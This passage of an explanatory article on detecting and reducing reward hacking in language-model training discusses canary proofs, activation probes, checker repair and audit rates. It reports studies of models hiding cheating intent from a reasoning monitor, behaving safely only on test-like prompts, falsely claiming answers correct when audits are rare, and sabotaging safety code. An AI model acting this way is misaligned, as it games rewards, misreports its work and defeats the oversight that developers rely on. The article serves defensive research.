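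GasStationManager also worried that discarding every model that a canary catches might leave models that have evolved to avoid canaries. The thread didn't settle whether this is realistic, but developers using GRPO can reduce the risk. If every attempt to prove a canary fails, the canary has no effect on the model. If a proof passes, the developers can drop that group of attempts before the update, so the reward never trains the model to recognise a canary.

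Choosing among whole runs is riskier. If developers keep restarting until a run triggers no canary, they may select a model that never found the loophole or one that uses it only on other theorems. It is safer to treat an accepted canary as a sign of a bug in the checker and fix the bug. After the fix, a model no longer gains an advantage by avoiding canaries.

In one variant, developers submit both a theorem and its negation, so they don't need to know beforehand which one is false. If they negate only the conclusion and keep the hypotheses, accepted proofs of both statements can also reveal that the hypotheses contradict each other. Neither version detects a sound theorem that misstates the original problem.

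*ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the idea to code. Its tests contradict the written specification, so any program that passes has violated the specification.

GasStationManager also asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to judge proofs without using Lean. Both spotted the unfinished step in the false miniF2F proof, but both rejected a valid proof because they couldn't follow its chained tactics. These models date from spring 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, language models are better for choosing proofs to recheck than for overruling Lean.

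### Signals from inside the model

Some detectors read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. They can work before an output is complete, and they don't depend on what the model writes about its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite probes that flagged cheating a model had learned through fine-tuning. Some of these signals also seem to stay stable during training. Zhang notes that in Wu and Tang's experiments, the concept directions found in the untrained model hardly moved during reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Developers could therefore choose a direction before training and keep using it.

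A detector can still fail when its direction is stable, because the model may start cheating in a way that has little to do with that direction. In the LeetCode experiments, the detectors lost accuracy in the runs where the model learned to cheat. Interpretability tools also cover only part of what a model computes. Zhang cites a recent tool that accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

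Internal signals are probably weakest on honest mistakes, which may look the same inside the model as correct work. Zhang tested a simple signal, the probability the trained models assigned to their own programs. Among programs matched by length, it separated incorrect programs that passed the tests from correct ones with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Reinforcement learning had not widened the difference much. Activation probes might detect more, but developers shouldn't assume that a model's confidence will reveal a bug the tests missed.

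### Repairing the checker

When developers find an error that a check accepted, they can often fix the check. Zhang calculated that repairing the test suites of the 18 worst exercises, out of 250, would remove about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests. Zhang based this figure on where the errors occurred and did not repair the suites and train again, although Gupta and Joshi present it as a result of repair. Some of the 18 exercises are on the list because their extended tests were wrong, so developers would need to check both sets of tests.

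Such repairs can be cheap. The automated loop mentioned earlier cost about 40 cents per coding task repaired. At that price, repairing 18 suites would cost about $7, although the tasks are different and a person would still have to review the new tests. The main benefit might be a more accurate reward, since replacing every suite in Zhang's experiment barely changed the models' ability on new exercises.

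Repairing the checker partway through a run changes what the reward measures. A sudden fall in the pass rate may only reflect stricter tests, so developers should rescore some older outputs with the repaired checker. If the model has already learned a loophole, returning to an earlier version may be better than hoping that further training will remove the behavior.

When repair is impossible, developers can base the reward on some steps on a trusted check that takes more resources to run. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their planted errors. Gupta and Joshi report that with the exact checker used every 10 steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

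A rough calculation suggests why the frequency of exact checks matters so much. If the exact checker sets the reward on one step in 10, a wrong answer containing the trigger still earns 0.9 on average, while an honest attempt by a model that is right 20% of the time earns 0.2. With exact checks on alternate steps, the trigger earns only 0.5, like the earlier trigger that worked half the time, which the models never exploited. The trigger itself probably survives because the exact checker gives full reward to a correct answer that happens to contain it. Running a trusted check on half of all steps takes a lot of resources, though, and developers who have them may prefer to run it on every step.

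Correcting the rewards by formula takes fewer resources but solves a narrower problem. If a checker errs at random and developers know its error rates, they can adjust each update to compensate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the correction needed only the false-negative rate, which the researchers estimated by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small model. With a checker that rejected certain formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. In another study, the same kind of correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rate. An error rate doesn't identify which outputs the checker misjudged. Nobody has tested these corrections against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

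### When visible cheating becomes rarer

If the measured rate of cheating falls after any of these corrections, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may be cheating in a way the detector misses or only in situations that nobody monitors.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that a detector can lose its value when a model is trained against it. They penalised a model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed the intention in its reasoning, so the rate of cheating the monitor detected fell much further than the actual rate.

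IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models received harmful requests in different writing styles. The models learned to refuse requests that looked like tests and to comply with those that looked like ordinary use. An auditor who wrote in a formal style could have concluded that the models were safe.

In another of these experiments, models reported whether their own answers were right. When audits were infrequent, they learned to say "correct" every time. Suppose an undetected false claim earns 1 point, a detected one loses P points, and an admission of failure earns nothing. A false claim then has a positive expected score whenever the chance of an audit is below 1/(1 + P). Removing that incentive requires auditing half of all claims if P is 1, but only a tenth if P is 9. Agents that report on their own work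 present the same problem, so their reports shouldn't count as evidence that cheating has stopped.

A model can also keep the ability to cheat after it has stopped cheating. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which an accurate reward reduced cheating to 3%, but the model was still capable of it. The low rate is good news as long as the accurate check stays in place, but the model may be a poor choice for later training with a weak checker.

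Developers can test these explanations by putting the finished model in a sandbox with the original loophole open, varying the wording so that the task doesn't resemble the training environment, and examining the results with a detector that never influenced training. If cheating stays rare under all these conditions, the model has probably changed. If the cheating returns, the correction may only have taught the model when to avoid the loophole.

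### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse on others. IBM Research reports that the exploits in its experiments often carried over to new tasks and helped models discover other exploits faster. Training a student model on a cheating teacher's outputs also made the student cheat more. The experiments used small games with planted loopholes, so they show that cheating can spread but don't measure how often it does in ordinary training.

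MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study at Anthropic. They taught a model about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it in coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat in those environments. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do so. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

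The researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose environments where the cheats worked, so the result doesn't measure the risk in a typical training run. The type of error probably matters too. Zhang points out that the accepted MBPP errors read as honest attempts, without the cheating that drives the spread in the Anthropic study. Rewarding a model for an unnoticed bug may not make it less trustworthy in general.

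Preventing the cheating also prevented the spread. With inoculation prompting, the model kept cheating, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared, perhaps because the model no longer associated the cheats with doing something wrong. The LeetCode experiments had a different aim, which was to stop the cheating itself.

Ordinary safety training was less dependable. After training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A developer who finds that a model has learned to cheat therefore needs to test its wider behaviour in the work it will actually do, such as editing code with real tools, as well as in conversation.
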